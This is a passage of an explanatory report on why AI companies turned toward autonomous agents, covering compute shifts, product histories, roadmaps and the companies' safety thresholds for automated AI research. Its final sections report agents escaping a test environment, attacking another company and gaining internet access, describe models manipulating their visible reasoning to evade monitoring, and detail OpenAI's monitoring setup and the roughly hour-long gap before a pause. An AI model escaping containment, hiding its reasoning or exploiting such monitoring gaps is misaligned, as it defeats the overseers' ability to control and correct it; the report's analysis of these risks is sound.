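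These percentages have different bases, and together they reveal roughly how OpenAI had divided the chips. If A is the original Astra-class allocation and B is the allocation to all other models, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. For every 1,000 GPUs in the data, the change would have looked like this:

| Models | Before | After | Change |
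|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| All others | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

Total compute use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. Researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra, which fits the figures. OpenAI concluded that compute remains "valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive, and that debates about the pace of AI should consider what restricted compute is used for next.

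A company can reassign its chips within days, whereas merging two product teams takes months. Cancelling or restricting one project frees chips for whichever project is next in line. If that project is building agents, it gains computing power even if nobody announces a new priority.

Compute doesn't always move this easily. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with strict limits. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, because many projects shared the affected environment. By contrast, the August restriction applied mainly to Astra, so researchers could switch to other models.

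The August figures also cover just one week in an unusual summer. Astra's share may already have been low, since most of the Astra-class compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. More importantly, OpenAI grouped the chips by model, not purpose. Researchers could have been training agents on chips in both groups, so the figures don't show compute moving from tool-like systems to agents.

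The closure of Sora is closer to that kind of move, though nobody has published numbers for it. Sora was tool-like, because it made a video when a user described one. Axios reported that it used a lot of compute when all the leading AI companies were short of compute. According to The Information, as quoted by Inc., OpenAI employees had complained that Sora was "a drag on the company's computing resources". OpenAI announced the closure the same month it paused its side quests.

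But it isn't clear that OpenAI moved Sora's chips to its work on agents, and it moved Sora's researchers to simulating the physical world instead, with the aim of improving robots. Sora's downloads had also fallen 45% by January. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from deeplearning.ai, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to put the resources into more profitable investments. A company with no interest in autonomy might have made the same decision.

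The most useful missing figure is the split of computing power between agents and everything else. None of the companies appears to publish it, and it would be hard to calculate fairly because the same model can power both a chatbot and an agent. For example, a company might use 40% of its compute to train a general model, 30% to run a chatbot on it, 20% to run agents on it and 10% to make images. Agents' share is 20% if the company counts only the compute that runs them, 60% if it also counts all the training, and 36% if it divides the training between the chatbot and agents in proportion to their use of the model.

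A single percentage would therefore mean little without the counting rule. A figure calculated the same way before and after a company set an autonomy goal would be much more useful, as would the number of staff on each project. The companies don't appear to publish either.

### From Operator to Dots

OpenAI has repeatedly merged its agents into newer ones. In early 2025 it had Operator, which could click and type in a remote web browser, and deep research, which read many web pages and wrote a report. VentureBeat describes ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as a merger of the two. The new agent could also run code and use a customer's files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

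| Launched | Product | What it added | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Operator | Acting on websites | Merged into ChatGPT agent |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Long research reports | Combined with Operator in ChatGPT agent |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Research and action in one system | Replaced by ChatGPT Work |
| October 2025 | Atlas | A web browser with ChatGPT | Scheduled to close in August 2026 |
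| February 2026 | Codex desktop app | Managing several coding agents at once | Became part of the ChatGPT desktop app |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Hours of work across apps and files | Still available in late October 2026 |
| September 2026 | Dots | Work that continues between conversations | Still available in late October 2026 |

ChatGPT agent was hard to use as an everyday assistant because OpenAI limited Plus subscribers to 40 requests a month, or little more than one a day. Answering the agent's questions didn't count towards the limit.

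The products that replaced it grew out of software development. devicebase's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the app, released in February, as a "command center" for coding agents. In April OpenAI used Codex to power shared agents for office teams. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) called them "an evolution of GPTs", the customised chatbots that users could already create. In July ChatGPT Work brought Codex's technology to a wider public. By then more than a million people were using Codex for work other than software development.

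OpenAI presented ChatGPT Work as a move "beyond answering questions" and the first step in a broader plan for ChatGPT. On the same day, it announced that it would close its Atlas browser and move the agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. It also began to retire group chats, in which several people could talk to ChatGPT together. *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) gives no reason for ending group chats, and the timing alone doesn't show that agents displaced them.

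Dots go further towards autonomy. Each has its own computer in the cloud and can keep working towards a goal when its user isn't talking to it. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting some dots text their users unprompted. Users decide what a dot may do on its own, so two people could give their dots very different amounts of freedom.

OpenAI was willing to step back from autonomy when a particular product wasn't working out, even if autonomy was its general direction. It delayed its shopping agents during the code red, and in March 2026 it decided to help people browse products but stop handling the purchases, as Axios reported. In November it began handling purchases again with ChatGPT Wallet, this time through Dots and with the user approving each payment.

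The release notes contain another hint that agents had priority in autumn 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT Work and Codex on 22 September, and began bringing them to ordinary chat on 7 October. By then it had started giving Work and Codex a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and it added a second GPT-6.1 model to both on 26 October. Chat may have come later simply because its versions needed extra work. The order was different in August, when chat received an updated GPT-5.6 model and Work and Codex did not change.

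OpenAI also improved its tool-like features during this period. In August it announced unlimited text chats for free users. In September it added flashcards, which help students learn by practising themselves. In October it added diagrams and calculators to chat answers, which people can use to explore a question themselves. The new desktop app still has a separate Chat mode for questions, alongside Work and Codex.

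Restaurant bookings are an especially clear example because they are the kind of errand companies like to give to agents. In August OpenAI added a feature to ordinary chat that shows available tables and leaves the user to choose one, but didn't offer it in ChatGPT Work. For a task this short, choosing from a list may be easier than explaining your preferences to an agent and checking what it booked.

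The notes list what OpenAI launched, but not how much work each launch took. New flashcards and a new agent each get an entry, although the flashcards may have taken a few engineers a month and the agent hundreds of people a year. The notes do show that OpenAI added agents to ChatGPT while still serving people who only want to ask it questions.

### Google and Anthropic

Google has also combined several agents into fewer products. Gemini Agent replaced Project Mariner, and Antigravity replaced Jules. Like OpenAI, Google put a coding platform near the centre of its work on agents. Engineers probably moved when these products closed, but the closures don't show how many, or whether they came from teams working on tool-like AI.

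Unlike OpenAI, Google kept its video generator, so declaring an "agentic era" evidently didn't require it to give up products that wait for a request. Google's research and product divisions also emphasised different things in 2026. Google DeepMind left autonomy out of its March framework for measuring progress, and two months later Google introduced Spark. The measures a company's researchers choose may have little influence on which products its managers decide to sell.

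Anthropic seems to have changed direction less. Axios said it kept a "tight focus" on coding tools, which first won over developers, and gradually attracted other customers with agents for office work. Heaven lists Claude Code and Claude Cowork as products similar to Codex. In March 2026 Axios described OpenAI as the company catching up, even though OpenAI had published its levels seven months before Anthropic's timeline.

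The effect of Anthropic's milestones is harder to detect because the company's course has been steadier. It announced Claude Code, its first coding agent, on the same day in February 2025 as its timeline of stages from "assists" to "pioneers", so work on the agent must have begun before the timeline was public.

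## Do the roadmaps cause the turn to agents, or describe it?

A roadmap causes a turn to agents if, without it, the company would have built fewer agents, or built them later or differently. Anthropic's timeline can't have led the company to start work on Claude Code, but it could have affected how much the company spent on agents afterwards. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without its levels, so the evidence must be indirect.

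### How a milestone could change what a company builds

Suppose an AI company has two teams making software for accountants. One is building an agent that reconciles a month's accounts by itself. The other is building a tool that highlights suspicious entries for the accountant to deal with. In early tests, each saves an accountant about two days a month. The chief executive then announces that the company's next milestone is a system that can do a week of work without help.

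The milestone could change what the company builds in four steps:

1. It defines success. The agent now counts as progress and the highlighter doesn't, although they are equally useful.
2. Managers give money, chips and staff to projects that they can present as steps towards the milestone.
3. Staff build those projects, because the resources and probably the promotions are there.
4. The highlighter gets less attention and falls behind.

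A year later the agent is much better than the highlighter, but its team has had far more money, so the comparison is no longer fair. The managers still conclude that they were right to back agents.

A roadmap can fail to influence the work at any step. Managers may praise the milestone but fund whatever sells, or staff may carry on as before but describe their work differently. There is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders defined success by how independently agents work, and some evidence that they chose research priorities accordingly. There is very little evidence on whether this affected promotions or caused useful tools to lose out to agents.

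Research on goal-setting supports parts of the chain. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Staw and Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph, written for a business school brochure, that contained grammatical errors and obvious errors of content. Students told only to "do your best" were more likely to correct both kinds than students given the goal of correcting one kind. In another experiment, people choosing stocks sacrificed quality when they had difficult goals for both quantity and quality. *Goals Gone Wild* suggests that goals which are easier to measure may get more attention. An AI company can count the hours an agent runs unattended much more easily than it can measure how well a person can follow what the agent did.

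Their best-known business case is the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s Ford set out to produce a car by 1970 that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Managers approved it without some of the safety checks, and the fuel tank turned out to be prone to catch fire in a collision. But Ford was already losing customers to foreign companies that sold small cars. It would probably have built a small, cheap car without the goal, though perhaps more slowly and with a safer tank.

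Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who did much of the original research on the benefits of goals, accused Ordóñez and colleagues of relying too much on anecdotes, according to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*. The reply, *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, restates the view that goals, like strong medicine, have real benefits and systematic side effects. The complaint is fair for the Pinto example, but the proofreading evidence came from an experiment.

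The two sides disagree about how much harm goals do, but both accept that specific, challenging goals change where people put their effort. The causal claim about roadmaps depends on little more than that. The weak point is that the experiments differ so much from work at an AI company. Students correcting one paragraph have no customers or competitors to influence where they put their effort.

### The semiconductor roadmap

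The computer chip industry is a closer comparison, because its roadmap was a technology plan that covered many companies over many years. A new generation of chips requires new machines and materials from many suppliers, and one late machine can delay everything else.

*Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how American chipmakers dealt with this. After a 1987 warning that the US industry was falling behind, they formed SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. William Spencer became chief executive in 1992 and adopted the goal of cutting the time between chip generations from three years to two. Chipmakers and suppliers then worked out together which technologies the next chips would need and when each had to be ready. They also identified the unsolved problems most likely to delay the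 schedule and put more research into them.

The industry did speed up. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Over four years, the earlier rate would cut the price of $100 worth of processing to about $13, and the later rate would cut it to about $2.

The published roadmap changed after the industry did. The first official edition, in 1994, expected a new generation about every three years. The next generation arrived a year early, but the roadmap didn't adopt a two-year cycle until its 1997 edition. So the written forecast can't have caused the initial acceleration by itself. SEMATECH's goal and the joint planning may have caused it, but Flamm also credits growing worldwide competition and doesn't separate its effect from theirs. He also isn't a detached observer, because he helped devise the government policy of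 opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

Once the two-year cycle was established, companies found it hard to leave. Some people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace to improve profits, but no company could safely slow down unless its rivals did too.

AI companies have no such joint schedule. OpenAI wrote its levels alone and without dates, and no group of suppliers has to deliver parts for "level 4" in the same month. Chip companies could coordinate openly because a US law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust cases. An AI roadmap can still influence other companies, but more loosely. If OpenAI announces an automated researcher for March 2028, Anthropic has a reason to plan for a rival that has one by then, even if it doubts the date.

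### Customers pay for finished code

The simplest rival explanation is that companies build agents because customers will buy them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes the companies' work on agents to business sense and user demand. A company that sells help with software can charge more for a working program than for advice on how to write one, because the customer no longer has to pay someone to write it.

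Demand for coding agents grew very fast in 2025 and 2026. *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's page from inter.capital and therefore a weak source, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue (the current rate of income continued for a year) at $1 billion in November 2025. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives later estimates. The available figures for OpenAI's Codex are user numbers, from Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) and DoNews.

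| Date | Claude Code, annualised revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | No figure |
| Early 2026 | $2.5 billion (February) | About 600,000 |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion | Over 5 million |
| August 2026 | $15.1 billion | About 20 million |

The last Codex figure may include ChatGPT Work users, since OpenAI began counting the two products together in July. Even so, few products grow this quickly.

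Two companies took 70% of what businesses spent on AI coding, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic's total revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That total covers everything Anthropic sells, but other figures in the company's filing suggest how much coding matters. Business users of Claude who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

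Demand explains why companies kept investing in coding agents better than it explains why they started. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, nine months before the $1 billion figure, and says in its filing that the product "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". If that's right, most customers weren't asking for such an agent beforehand. Somebody at Anthropic had to believe in agents before there were sales, and a roadmap is one possible source of that belief.

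### Checkable work and competing companies

Code also suits reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and a computer runs the program's tests after each one. An attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In a simple version of the method, the training signal for an attempt is

signal = score − average score

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The passing attempts get a signal of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25, so training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely. Nobody has to judge the individual steps, so a developer can train a model on long tasks if a computer can check the result.

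DoNews similarly says that programmers, as customers, can tell more easily than most office workers whether an AI system has finished the job, because they already have clearly defined tasks and test results. Those tasks and tests make coding agents easier to sell as well as easier to train.

But checkable results don't always favour agents. A developer can use the same method on a tool-like system that answers one maths question at a time. Agents have an advantage when the work requires action along the way, such as running a program to see where it crashes. This explanation works well for coding agents and poorly for personal assistants, since no automatic test can check whether someone will enjoy the holiday an agent booked.

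Competition may explain some of the rest. OpenAI released its command-line version of Codex in April 2025, two months after the preview of Claude Code, and Huxiu describes the two as similar in form. According to Huxiu, OpenAI at first treated Codex as a research project and gave it far fewer resources than it gave ChatGPT. In early 2026 Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code. OpenAI improved it rapidly from February, and by June it was one of the company's strategic products.

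If Huxiu is right about the resources, this is some evidence against the idea that the levels drove OpenAI's spending. OpenAI had listed agents as its third level in July 2024, and Altman had called them the next step, yet the company's main coding agent remained a minor project until a rival's was far ahead. But Huxiu's article doesn't give budgets, and OpenAI was also spending on other agents in 2025.

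In July 2026, within hours of OpenAI's announcement that its agents had passed 7 million weekly users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, as 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Usage limits are quick to change, so this response shows how closely the two companies watch each other but is weak evidence about their research. In November, OpenAI was still promoting Codex to win business customers from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

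Competition is also one of the companies' reasons for automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a filing, but Pachocki gives much the same reason for OpenAI's priorities, even though the two companies have very different public milestones.

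### Branwen's argument that agents beat tools

The most general rival explanation predates all the AI roadmaps. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to the driver. An agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky thought an AI that only showed its answer could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

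Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that such tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. One is economic. People who ask for directions want to get somewhere, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down, and the delay matters more as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work by an AI system and one hour of approvals by a person. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If a better system does its part in one hour, removing the person saves half.

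Branwen also points to chess tournaments in which people could use computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, people left more to them, and from about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study, or picks its next experiment after seeing the last result, can learn more from the same effort than one that works through a fixed list. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can also act when that would help.

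This proof depends on the agent having learned when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges. It applies to the best possible agent, but a real one may delete the wrong file. It also leaves out the harm mistakes can do. A company might reasonably prefer a slightly less capable tool that can't send money to a stranger.

Another objection is that tools and agents may specialise. Large language models learn most of what they know by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. The same model can then power both a chatbot and an agent, so a company doesn't have to choose between them. Branwen's view of training is similar, since the essay calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

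Branwen expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents without removing the pressure to use them. The forecast had no date, which makes it hard to refute. But Branwen correctly anticipated the general direction eight years before OpenAI's levels, using only arguments about economics and learning, so the levels are less necessary to explain the turn to agents.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

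OpenAI was working on agents long before July 2024. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform for training AI to play games and use websites through the screen, keyboard and mouse. WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, followed links and quoted what it found. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse, run code and use services such as restaurant booking.

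The executives who put agents on the list in 2024 knew about all this, so the levels at least partly described a direction the company had already taken. The phrase "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's 2018 charter could have had an earlier influence, but Universe is older than the charter too.

Later events don't follow the roadmap closely either. OpenAI executives seem to have stopped using the levels in public after January 2025, yet the company's agent business then grew much larger. In December 2025 Altman delayed several agents because competition from Google threatened ChatGPT. If the levels had been the main cause, OpenAI's interest in agents should have faded with them, unless staff kept using them internally or the research intern goal replaced them.

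OpenAI announced its intern goal in October 2025, but the median researcher's use of agents rose most steeply from late July 2026. Willison (2026) guesses that researchers had by then gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. That would suggest they adopted agents when the agents became good enough, and that the announcement made little difference. The goal may still have affected development if OpenAI worked harder on Astra's abilities as an agent to meet it.

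### What three companies can show

OpenAI ranked agents as a stage of progress, Google DeepMind's researchers treated autonomy separately from capability, and Anthropic had no numbered levels, but all three companies built agents. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that let Claude operate a computer, about three months before OpenAI launched Operator.

Their products have also converged. OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic began merging Cowork, its agent for office work, with its ordinary chat application in September. So a company doesn't need a list that includes agents to build them or put them at the centre of its main product.

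The comparison is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's levels had *no* effect, because the companies influence one another. Suppose, for illustration, that the levels led OpenAI to move 10% of its staff to agents, and that Google and Anthropic each responded by moving 8%. The companies would differ by only two percentage points, even though the levels had caused almost all of the change at all three. The levels could even have had their largest effect outside OpenAI.

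There is also no proper control group, because Google DeepMind's scheme still includes a scale of autonomy and Anthropic's timeline still mentions hours of independent work. A better comparison would include a company that had similar models and funding, had little contact with the other three, and measured progress by something like how much its users' own decisions improved. No such company exists. With only three cases, a single unusual chief executive could also account for any difference.

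### Pace, emphasis and neglect

Roadmaps probably didn't set the direction. The work on agents started too early for that, and too many other forces push companies the same way. It is much more plausible that roadmaps affect how fast companies move, which agents they build first and what they neglect. Competitors pushed Ford towards small cars, but Ford's own goal affected the deadline and the safety checks. Chipmakers were going to make smaller circuits anyway, but planning together may have shortened each generation by a year.

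Among AI projects, the claim that roadmaps cause the turn to agents is most plausible for OpenAI's automated researcher. Customers would pay for coding agents even if OpenAI had no roadmap, but nobody outside the company is directly buying the automated researcher. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI gives mathematics lower priority also concerns this goal. But OpenAI might have made the same choice for fear of falling behind rivals, in which case the roadmap only set the date.

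A company that sets a milestone is most likely to neglect qualities that the milestone leaves out and that are hard to measure. For agents, these could include how easily a person can understand a half-finished task and take it over. The Defense Science Board found similar neglect in military drones. For AI companies, this is still a prediction, because nobody seems to have compared the effort they put into such features before and after setting a milestone.

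Milestones can also affect reporting. Ordóñez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with specific, challenging goals were more likely to misstate their results, especially when they fell just short of the target. They also warn that people who set their own goals may choose easy ones. Both points are good general reasons for someone other than the company to write the test, particularly for a goal with a public deadline, but they are not evidence that OpenAI misreported its progress on the intern.

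Companies could keep the benefits of a goal while narrowing people's attention less. Locke and Latham themselves recommend learning goals over performance goals for complex work. An AI company could aim to learn which research tasks go better when a person stays involved, and then decide how much autonomy to give its agents. With that goal, finding that people should stay involved would count as progress.

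### Records that would settle it

Internal records could show much more than public announcements, as long as they date from when managers made their decisions. People explaining a choice two years later may sincerely remember a strategy that nobody had at the time.

| Record | If the roadmap caused the change | If the company would have changed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets for staff and chips | Agents' share rises soon after the milestone, before sales or test results improve | Agents' share rises after strong sales, a better model or a rival's launch |
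| Promotion criteria | Staff advance for reducing human involvement, even if the product is no more useful | Staff advance for useful or profitable work of either kind |
| Cancelled projects | Managers drop promising tools because they don't advance the milestone | Managers drop weak projects, including weak agents |

Promotion criteria would also help explain how widely staff use agents. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that 98% of its employees used Codex agents. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this figure comes entirely from the company. Employees may use agents because agents save time, or because their managers expect it. If using agents counts towards a promotion, even near-universal use is poor evidence that they help.

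Cancelled projects would probably be the best evidence, as long as the decision was close. Sora isn't a good test, because OpenAI had other reasons to close it, but the accounting software would be a much better one. If two versions saved customers the same amount of time at the same cost, and managers wrote that they were cancelling one because it still needed an accountant, then the milestone would have changed what the company built. One such memo would prove the effect in a single case, and budgets over several years could show whether it was large.

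## Why are the same milestones treated as dangers in company safety rules?

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under its own safety rules, a model that could fully automate AI research would require the company to halt development until it had worked out strong enough safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use danger thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt, and each company has at least one for AI systems that do AI research.

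The companies worry mainly that if AI systems greatly accelerate AI research, dangerous new abilities could appear faster than people can find them and respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that people might then struggle to keep control of the AI system itself.

### Where the thresholds are

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company promised in August 2026 to revise it, but doesn't appear to have published a new version as of early December. The other thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last changed in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last changed in April.

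| Company and level | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research: either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
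| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, ambitious security research, and published risk reports with outside review |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | AI has sped up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
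| Google, automation level 1 | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and a safety case as above |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Google's security levels, which follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, describe how well a company protects a model from theft or tampering.

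OpenAI's wording is the firmest. Google doesn't require a safety case before it develops a model further, and it may accept weaker security if competitors protect similar models no better. It also says level 4 security would do little good unless the whole industry adopted it.

Anthropic divides its policy into a plan it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that a company should be able to argue convincingly that no insider, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, because if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

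GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. The current policy commits it to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have good safeguards and its own are worse. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic may still pause.

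#### Measuring the acceleration

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, companies ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year to train their models, and better methods make that power three times as effective, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because twice as much research doesn't always produce twice as much progress.

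In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to the observed pace of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI doing research, and AI brought it back to the old rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace. It reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

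METR estimated in autumn that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, nearly a doubling. The estimate isn't conclusive, because Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and also considers whether the acceleration is likely to grow.

None of the three companies sets a threshold for how long an agent can work alone. In 2025 OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into three, kept formal thresholds only for self-improvement, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, but would lead to more testing. Both companies seem to consider autonomy dangerous mainly when combined with other abilities, such as hacking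 or AI research.

### OpenAI's goals beside its thresholds

The research intern goal most resembles OpenAI's High threshold, but the goal is based on the tasks a system can do, while the threshold is based on how much the system helps research staff. The threshold requires help equivalent to a mid-career engineer's, which is more valuable than an intern's. OpenAI could therefore have met the intern goal, as it says it did in September 2026, without crossing the threshold.

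In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold much closer to the intern, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy, and the current version has no separate threshold for entry-level research. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid crossing the old threshold. It had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the newer policy covers misaligned systems that companies rely on heavily.

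OpenAI's automated researcher could be above or below the Critical threshold. A system as good as an average OpenAI scientist might meet the 2028 goal without being superhuman. But OpenAI could run thousands of copies of it, and if those copies cut the time between model generations to a fifth, they would cross the threshold even though none of them was superhuman.

That second route is slow to confirm. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would be sure only after about three generations, or progress that would have taken 65 weeks at the 2024 pace. The superhuman research scientist is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman".

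The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and also argues that OpenAI shouldn't judge its own models. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI tested its capacity for self-improvement. This is a serious gap because OpenAI also decides when it has reached its research goals. It has a reason to announce an automated researcher early and to delay classifying a model as Critical.

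OpenAI's rules allow it to build the automated researcher, provided it works out the safeguards before going further, so the goal and the threshold don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI has set a target date for the researcher, but its framework doesn't describe the safeguards or set a date for them.

### Why build it anyway?

OpenAI says automated researchers could help make AI safe. The company's first goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement process. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research, alignment researchers would fall behind without the same help.

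Anthropic's April experiment, in which Claude agents did better than two human researchers on an alignment problem, is some evidence that AI can provide this help. But much of alignment research is working out what to measure, and the experiment didn't test that.

The companies also want stronger AI for defence. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including protecting its systems from other models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports Pachocki's view that the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The argument can still be sound if somebody else would build the dangerous systems anyway, but it is much weaker if rivals are moving fast mainly because OpenAI is.

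The main objection is that an automated researcher would also speed up capability research, perhaps more than it speeds up alignment research. Suppose each year of capability progress at the present pace creates a year of work for alignment researchers, and automation makes capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. After one year, there would be four years' worth of new problems and two years' worth of solutions, so alignment research would have fallen two years behind despite moving faster.

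This difference is plausible because computers can score many capability tests automatically, while people still disagree about how to tell whether a model has good values. OpenAI could compensate by assigning most of its automated researchers to alignment or by slowing its capability work. Either would be harder to sustain if competitors were using their automated researchers to build better models.

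People would also have to decide whether to trust the research. An automated researcher with its own goals might produce safety results that were wrong in ways that served those goals. Anthropic's policy warns that models which cross its threshold may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and may also be good at deception, so the evidence they produce needs very careful checking.

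Monitoring AI models is becoming harder. Companies often do it by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Pachocki says newer models can manipulate that reasoning and can do some complex tasks without writing any. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by the level of confidence in monitoring.

In the post announcing the intern and strong progress towards the researcher, OpenAI conceded that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", Kahn reports. Pachocki wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

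### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to slow down twice that year, first after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company in July, and again after a research model gained limited internet access in September.

The July attack raised doubts about how OpenAI applied its thresholds. The company was treating its newest model as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

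OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published the account on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra remained paused until they met new security requirements.

Before work resumed, OpenAI isolated the computers on which models run code, and redesigned its networks so that a single break-in shouldn't give a model access to the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity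 it covers.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the concern is found, which is a long time when it can write and run a program in minutes.

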